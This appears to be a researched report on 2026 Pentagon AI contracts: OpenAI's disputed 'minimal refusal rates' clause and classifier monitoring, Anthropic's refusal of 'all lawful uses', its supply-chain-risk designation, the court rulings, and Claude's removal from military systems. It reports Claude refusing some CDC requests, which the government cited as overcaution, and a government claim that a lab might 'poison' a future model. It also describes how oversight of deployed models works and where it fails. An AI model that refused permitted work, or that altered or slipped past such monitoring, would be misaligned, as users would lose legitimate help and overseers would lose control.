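One released document, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, signed with the government on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes what happened when its reporters asked about the clause.

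A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and final contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested the document might be a draft but could not explain why the government had released it.

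OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. He said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released papers marks this one as a draft. These facts and the lawyer's first answer support the view that OpenAI accepted the clause. The signature is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two sides could have changed the text and kept the version number. OpenAI's denial is also categorical, and the company would be embarrassed if the final contract contradicted it. The Pentagon's denial is narrower, since it would still be true if the clause had been in force for three weeks and then removed. The 27 February version has the same heading about Mission Models,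 but the government redacted the text below it. The Intercept discloses that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.

OpenAI's explanation at least confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. The Pentagon had a practical reason to ask, because the ordinary ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for airstrikes and so would be of little use to staff who plan them. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means little or no safeguards, though OpenAI could still monitor or block uses in other ways. But a refusal stops a request even when nobody from the company is watching, which matters on a network that few OpenAI employees can see.

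### Signing as Anthropic was expelled

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified AI service in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and described its safeguards there as "supporting all lawful uses". The month before, a Pentagon memorandum had called for an "any lawful use" term in AI contracts. OpenAI had therefore accepted the principle for office work, where the stakes were fairly low, 18 days before it agreed to something similar for classified work.

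OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on classified networks on 27 February. This was a few hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. President Trump announced airstrikes on Iran less than a day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Altman later called the agreement "definitely rushed".

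OpenAI gave its reasons the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said that it had previously stayed out of classified work for the Pentagon because its safeguards were not ready, that the armed forces needed strong AI, and that it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the labs. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed the action against Anthropic.

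The earlier steps help explain the speed. OpenAI already had a contract to amend and officials who knew its products, and it had worked on the Pentagon's terms of use for an unclassified service. But xAI also agreed to terms for classified systems that February, as Warren notes, without OpenAI's history at Los Alamos or with Anduril, so those two partnerships were probably not necessary. The 2025 prototype agreement, which both companies had, is a more plausible cause, along with the Pentagon's wish to replace a supplier that had refused its terms.

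### What the limits cover

OpenAI says it has three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The company gives four reasons to believe these will hold:

- The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI controls its "safety stack", the filters and checks around the model.
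- Employees with security clearances take part in the work.
- The contract contains limits, and American law adds others.

The contract language that OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes", with restrictions. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause has effect only where another rule already requires human control. Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that its own policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon interprets itself. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic had wanted outright bans that would apply even to uses the government considered legal.

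OpenAI's stronger argument is technical. The company says that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry its own model, and that the agreement covers only models in the cloud. This would rule out a drone that flies and attacks with an OpenAI model on board, but not a model in a data centre that chooses targets for another system to attack. For that case, OpenAI has to rely on its filters, its staff and the contract.

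Surveillance raised the same problem as in Google's agreement, because the government can lawfully buy Americans' personal data and analyse it with AI, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026).

On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that dealt with much of this objection. It bars the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, expressly including through personal data that the government has bought. The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" still leave a gap. In her letter to the Pentagon in July, Warren asked whether its AI contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which an agency collects information about Americans while looking for something else.

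The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Poulson points out that OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. Nakasone led the NSA and Cyber Command at the same time, so the two organisations are close. The contract is consistent with the Pentagon's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command and the contract was for training. But the exclusion covers less of the Pentagon's secret work than a reader might assume.

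OpenAI says that a later change in the law would not loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published extract gives a version date only for the Pentagon's weapons policy. It cites the surveillance laws by name, and a court might read those citations as including later amendments. The full contract could settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

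### Who would notice a breach

OpenAI says it can check compliance independently, partly by running classifiers, which are programs that flag or block certain kinds of request. This is an advantage over a lab that hands over a model and doesn't monitor its use. On a classified network, however, only cleared staff can investigate what the classifiers flag, and secrecy rules might keep most of OpenAI's safety researchers and some of its directors from learning of a problem.

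Employees posted to military units would have little say in how the Pentagon uses the models. According to Techzine, Altman told staff at a company meeting in March that the Pentagon wanted their technical expertise but that OpenAI should not give an opinion on whether the Pentagon's operational decisions were good or bad. An engineer could therefore report a breach of the contract but would be expected not to criticize a lawful strike as unwise.

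OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. Ending the contract would be a drastic response to anything short of a serious and proven violation, and it would expose OpenAI to the same risk of retaliation as Google.

Khlaaf told The Intercept that private companies should not be deciding what restrains a state at war, since that is the state's duty. On this view, a stricter contract would not solve the problem, and Congress would have to set the rules. To inform Congress's work on this, Warren asked the Pentagon to say by 20 July 2026 whether OpenAI's terms had changed between the end of February and 1 May. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements on classified networks with eight companies, including OpenAI.

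### ChatGPT Mil and NATO

The unclassified service took longer than the classified agreement. OpenAI and the Pentagon started work on it in February and expected to launch it in early July, but launched it on 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). They had to build a separate environment for the model, called ChatGPT Mil, find computing power for it and keep track of users with different security restrictions. The NSA also looked for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The Department of War described the launch as the "adoption phase" of the partnership that began in 2025, and approved the service for IL5 data.

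Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil joined Google's Gemini on a platform that already had 1.7 million users. Officials from both sides told Nextgov that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. A defence official said the department wanted several models so that staff could choose the best one for each task. That choice makes OpenAI easier to replace, because a user who loses ChatGPT can switch to Gemini on the same platform. OpenAI could not use the separate environment for its commercial customers, so it would lose more of its investment by leaving than the Pentagon would.

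OpenAI has since expanded its defence work beyond the United States. In March it was exploring a deal with NATO, and by November it had given the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). That month, OpenAI helped NATO personnel build and deploy AI agents in an exercise. The work resembles the cybersecurity project that OpenAI cited in 2024 when it removed its ban, but the customer is now a military alliance with its own plans and procedures, and OpenAI is helping the alliance's staff build tools around its models.

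## Anthropic: cleared for classified work, then excluded

OpenAI signed its agreement covering classified networks just as the Pentagon was expelling Anthropic, whose Claude models had been in classified use since 2024. Anthropic is the only frontier lab known to have refused a Pentagon demand after the military had come to rely on its model. The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour.

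### Two years of growing use

Anthropic builds Claude, a family of general-purpose language models, and publishes research on their effects on society. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigns publicly for AI safety, but the company entered military and intelligence work early. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Palantir made it available to them on classified networks. By the end of that year the Pentagon was using it "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

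In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users. These users reached the models through partner companies' platforms, and other contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified data, at Impact Levels 4 and 5. In July Anthropic signed its two-year prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million. In August it agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

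Path dependence would predict some of this growth, because vetting and approvals are set-up costs that each new customer helped to pay for. But Anthropic also deliberately chose to serve intelligence users, training a separate model for them and going through 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic also loosened its rules for these customers. By January 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. The government knew about both prohibitions when it cleared the company, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded them as a security risk before March 2026.

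### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic protects the ordinary version of Claude by training the model to behave safely, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring software is weaker. It gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

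The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare therefore depended on the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed, and it could not change the model or shut it down once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To alter its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

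Suppose an intelligence unit used Claude Gov to sort through the movements of millions of Americans. The model might refuse, if its training led it to treat the request as harmful. If it complied, Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it, and most of the people who knew would have signed secrecy agreements. Even if Anthropic found out, the copy on the classified network would keep working. Anthropic could complain to the partner company, go to court, or decline to supply the next model.

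The contract still constrained the Pentagon to some degree. Military lawyers review contracts, and an official who knows a use is forbidden has to seek an exception or knowingly break the terms. The Pentagon was determined to remove the two prohibitions, which suggests it expected to be bound by them.

In February 2026, OpenAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic's but kept its own filters and cleared staff. Anthropic had almost no way to check whether anyone was following its terms.

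Training is a separate restriction that became important in court. The judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a set of written principles, called a constitution, on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Claude keeps these dispositions wherever it runs, so it might refuse a military request that the contract allows.

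### The demand to drop every limit

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI service for its staff. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

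Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. On surveillance, Anthropic thought that AI enabled things existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect people. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could kill people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms.

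On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued a memorandum on AI strategy. A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already demanded this term in its negotiation with Anthropic, and the memorandum extended the demand to every supplier. That probably made a compromise harder, because any exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other labs to ask for one.

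The argument also became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. He gave an interview on the subject to the New York Times in February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael complained in their emails about the publicity.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act,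 a law for directing private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said he could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### Exclusion

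At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even to answer customers' emails.

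Michael then wrote a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March explaining why Anthropic was a risk, and Hegseth signed the formal finding the next day. Anthropic received notice of the finding on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on the appeal court's account, gives 6 March.

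Other agencies acted sooner. The GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its AI service on 27 February, and the Treasury, the State Department and several others followed. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them.

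### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to decide how the armed forces fight. In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking to "grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either prohibition. If so, a commander might have needed the company's approval during an operation.

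Part of this argument is about who has the authority to decide, since voters elect the president and Congress makes the laws, while Amodei holds no elected office. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed a brief for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology staying in the system while keeping control over lawful military uses.

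The Pentagon could also point to two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. And during a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier how Claude was being used in it. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might try to interfere.

Lin found both incidents weak as evidence. The CDC had been using the commercial model, which is more cautious, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Michael could not name anything Anthropic had done to stop the military operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The government's evidence did not show whether the executive was worried about morality, the law or Claude's ability to do the task.

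The Pentagon's point about authority is stronger than its evidence of danger. A military planner has good reason to want a tool that works for every lawful order, and may reasonably switch suppliers to get one. Anthropic never disputed this. But the argument only justifies changing supplier, and the government had gone much further by trying to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from private companies whose only involvement was selling to the military.

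### One finding under two laws

Hegseth's finding relied on two laws. In its brief to the appeal court, Anthropic (2026) stressed that he had made a separate designation under each, using separate powers. The older law, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology across the government. The two laws define "supply chain risk" similarly, but a few important words differ.

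| | Older defence law (section 3252) | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Intended effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "manipulate" the product |
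| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

The early rulings differed too. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the designation under the older law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains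 AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then fighting Iran. MeriTalk reported that the designation still blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley, lists several concessions the Justice Department also made about the reach of the older law. Contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The remaining restriction was far narrower than the total ban Hegseth had announced on social media.

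### Why the district court ruled for Anthropic

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government argued that a dispute over contract terms was not speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had argued publicly about how the government should use AI.

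She relied largely on the government's own words for the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No government record had described Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this, partly because government lawyers had said their real worry was a secret change to a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the worry, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed it. But OpenAI and Google later accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon did not designate either company.

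The timing is more ambiguous than Lin suggests. She stressed that the sanctions came the day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set the deadline and described the punishment two days before that statement, and the sanctions came almost exactly when he had said they would if Anthropic refused. A contract refusal could explain sanctions on that schedule, but it cannot easily explain why agencies with no role in defence had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

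Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. She cited a ruling from nine days earlier in which the D.C. Circuit had required notice and a chance to respond for Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The government can act before holding a hearing in an emergency, but it had not shown that there was one. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's main technical claim, which was wrong, that the company might disable Claude or alter it in the middle of a battle. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government dropped this claim and argued that the company might "poison" a later version.

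Lin then ruled that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition. Congress had written that law to deal with covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that an IT supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

The Pentagon also failed to follow required procedures. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

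Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin cancelled both the designation under the older law and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and decided to issue a permanent injunction. But she said the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers and end its contracts lawfully, so even a complete victory in court would not have entitled Anthropic to keep its military work.

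### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 law, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas and Rao's questions at the hearing in May had suggested this outcome. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

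Katsas, writing for the majority, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk.

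The ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that both verbs require bad intent, because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority instead used the ordinary dictionary meanings. To manipulate is to operate or control something skilfully, and to deny is to refuse. On this reading, what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply chain risk even if its motives are good.

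The majority also disagreed with Lin on the First Amendment, holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The 2018 law lets an agency act before giving notice when there is an urgent security need, and the majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. The Pentagon considered the objections and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

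Henderson used the same methods of interpretation and reached the opposite conclusion. In the passages CCIA quotes, she argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also argued that if enforcing a licence counts as manipulation, as it does under the majority's definition, then any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product.

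Her objection is hard to answer, because software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products. The majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat an ordinary licence term as a security threat whenever it disliked the term. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind do not fit the court's dictionary definitions.

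The majority's best argument, that Claude is different from ordinary software, applies to every lab's models. A customer can read an accounting program's restrictions and plan around them, but a language model's refusals come out of its training, and nobody can list them all in advance. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon has since put several of those on its classified networks.

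The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different statutes. But they give conflicting accounts of why the government acted, and only one can be right about the finding that Hegseth signed on 3 March.

### What is still undecided

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably rehear it. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch.

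In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. At both sides' request, that court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit could now consider the case, and would have to decide how much weight to give the D.C. Circuit's view of the government's motives.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them, but other agencies may use it. The ban on private companies' other dealings with Anthropic is gone, and the government no longer defends it. Anthropic has lost the Pentagon as a customer but has so far avoided the wider punishment that Hegseth threatened.

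### Did the Pentagon hold Anthropic up?

The order of events fits a hold-up. Anthropic had gone through the vetting and built Claude Gov before the Pentagon demanded that it drop its limits. The limits had been there all along, so the government was changing the terms.

But most of the pressure came from the government's power to deter Anthropic's other customers, rather than from Anthropic's specialised investments. No car maker had that power over Fisher Body. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. Even if "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, the loss would be twenty times the most the agreement could pay in a year. Anthropic made this estimate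 while arguing that it had been harmed, but the government offered no evidence against it.

Under Klein's theory, a threatened company will refuse a new term if accepting it would hurt the company more than the threatened action, or if it expects the threat to fail. Both may have been true of Anthropic. The company said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and it could expect to lose staff and customers by doing so. It could also expect a court to block the most extreme measures, and Lin did so within a month.

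Anthropic's survival is therefore only partial evidence that a lab can refuse and stay in business. The government pointed to reports from April and June that the company's revenue and valuation were rising. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was already in force. But the designation under the 2018 law, which the injunction never covered, has been in effect since March. A successful lab can apparently survive being shut out of Pentagon work. Nobody knows whether it could survive a ban on dealing with any of the Pentagon's suppliers, because Hegseth's ban lasted less than a month.

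Anthropic's bargaining position was also unusually strong because the government still wanted its technology. On 7 April Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed officials on it. Ten days later Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around the same time the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a security risk. A lab whose model was easier to replace might have had less room to refuse.

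Anthropic's earlier concessions fit path dependence better than its refusal does. Its terms for national security users were already looser than its commercial ones, and in autumn 2025 it offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It may have done so because it had more to lose by then, or because it had concluded that they were unnecessary. The two restrictions it refused to drop were few enough to defend publicly, but the Pentagon could also present them as the only obstacle to the military getting a tool that every other supplier was willing to provide.

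The Pentagon had become dependent too. Hegseth wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies, but in the same post he required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. If the military could have switched at once, it would not have needed a supplier it called untrustworthy during a war. Anthropic could have used this dependence to bargain for better terms. But before the department designated the company, Amodei had offered to help it replace Claude, which made the threat of a sudden withdrawal less credible and gave the department an orderly way out.

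## Taking Claude out of military systems and signing other suppliers

The removal of Claude is a test of how far the Pentagon had come to depend on one lab. Customers usually drop a product because it works badly or a rival's works better, which makes it hard to measure the burden of leaving. The Pentagon had no such complaint about Claude. Hegseth praised it three days before he banned it, and a defence official had conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. The time and trouble of removing Claude are therefore a fairly direct measure of the Pentagon's switching cost, meaning what it had to spend or give up to change partner.

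Replacing Claude was easier for the military than it would have been if Anthropic had abruptly cut off service. The copies on military systems kept working, because Anthropic could not shut them down, and the company offered to help with the move. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". But the United States went to war with Iran the day after the ban, so the people who had to replace Claude were also using it in the war.

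### What the court record establishes

Trump's six-month deadline passed on 27 August 2026, and the 180-day deadline set by the Pentagon's chief information officer passed around the start of September. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the 180-day order covered all the department's systems and networks. It also required officials to remove Anthropic's products from the lists and marketplaces that military offices use to buy technology, and to write the ban into current and future defence contracts.

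Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models left by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, had a harder task because it was paying for work that involved Claude, and it told its teams to pause that work. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

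An agency whose staff typed questions into a chatbot could block it, but the Pentagon also had contractors' products with Claude built in. Judge Lin's ruling confirms that such products existed, but the details of what they did and how hard they were to change come from press reports, mostly based on anonymous officials and contractors.

### What the military had built on Claude

The most detailed account is a Reuters report from 19 March, carried by Air Force Times (2026). Two people familiar with Palantir's Maven Smart System said that it used prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

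Developers adjust their prompts until a particular model gives usable answers. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so developers have to rewrite and retest them when they switch. Pentagon developers also expected to lose the AI agents they had made to sift large amounts of data. Once a system has been changed, officials have to certify it for military use. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

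Some of the disruption was immediate. One official said staff were using programs such as Excel to do by hand some of the searches through large datasets that Claude had done for them. An IT contractor said career technical staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". These users made switching harder, as typists trained on QWERTY did.

Many people also expected the ban to end. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement while they kept building workflows with Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving to OpenAI, Google or xAI at once and leaving Anthropic in a way that let them return quickly. This is the effect of expectations that Pierson describes, so the length of the removal reflects politics as well as technical difficulty.

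Contractors that had built less on Claude moved away from it faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes Alexander Harstrick, an investor in defence start-ups, as saying that ten of his fund's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

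### How long the removal took

Claude remained in use during the war with Iran. On 5 March, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a CBS News report, based on anonymous sources, that the military was using Claude in the war. Less than two weeks later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed this on the record. He said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). This did not breach Trump's order, which allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude for six months.

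In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 26 August, a day before Trump's deadline, BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report, reported that 90% of Anthropic products had been removed and that the new finishing date was the end of September.

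Two weeks later Emil Michael gave the same figure. He said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90% had moved and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Either the removal had stalled or the figure was rough. It is unclear from either report what the 90% measures. If it were a count of products, a little-used chatbot would count as much as a targeting tool.

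On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was a little over seven months after the ban and about five weeks after the deadlines. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish summary of BBC reporting, notes that nobody has explained the delay.

In the same article, former defence officials and contractors contradict Michael. They told the BBC that the military used Claude until late September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Genbeta also reports that Claude was still inside Maven after the deadline. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memorandum against it, so he had reason to present the change as quick and easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some had already left the department. Both accounts could be partly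 true if Palantir had switched Maven's main functions months earlier and left Claude running in some older workflows.

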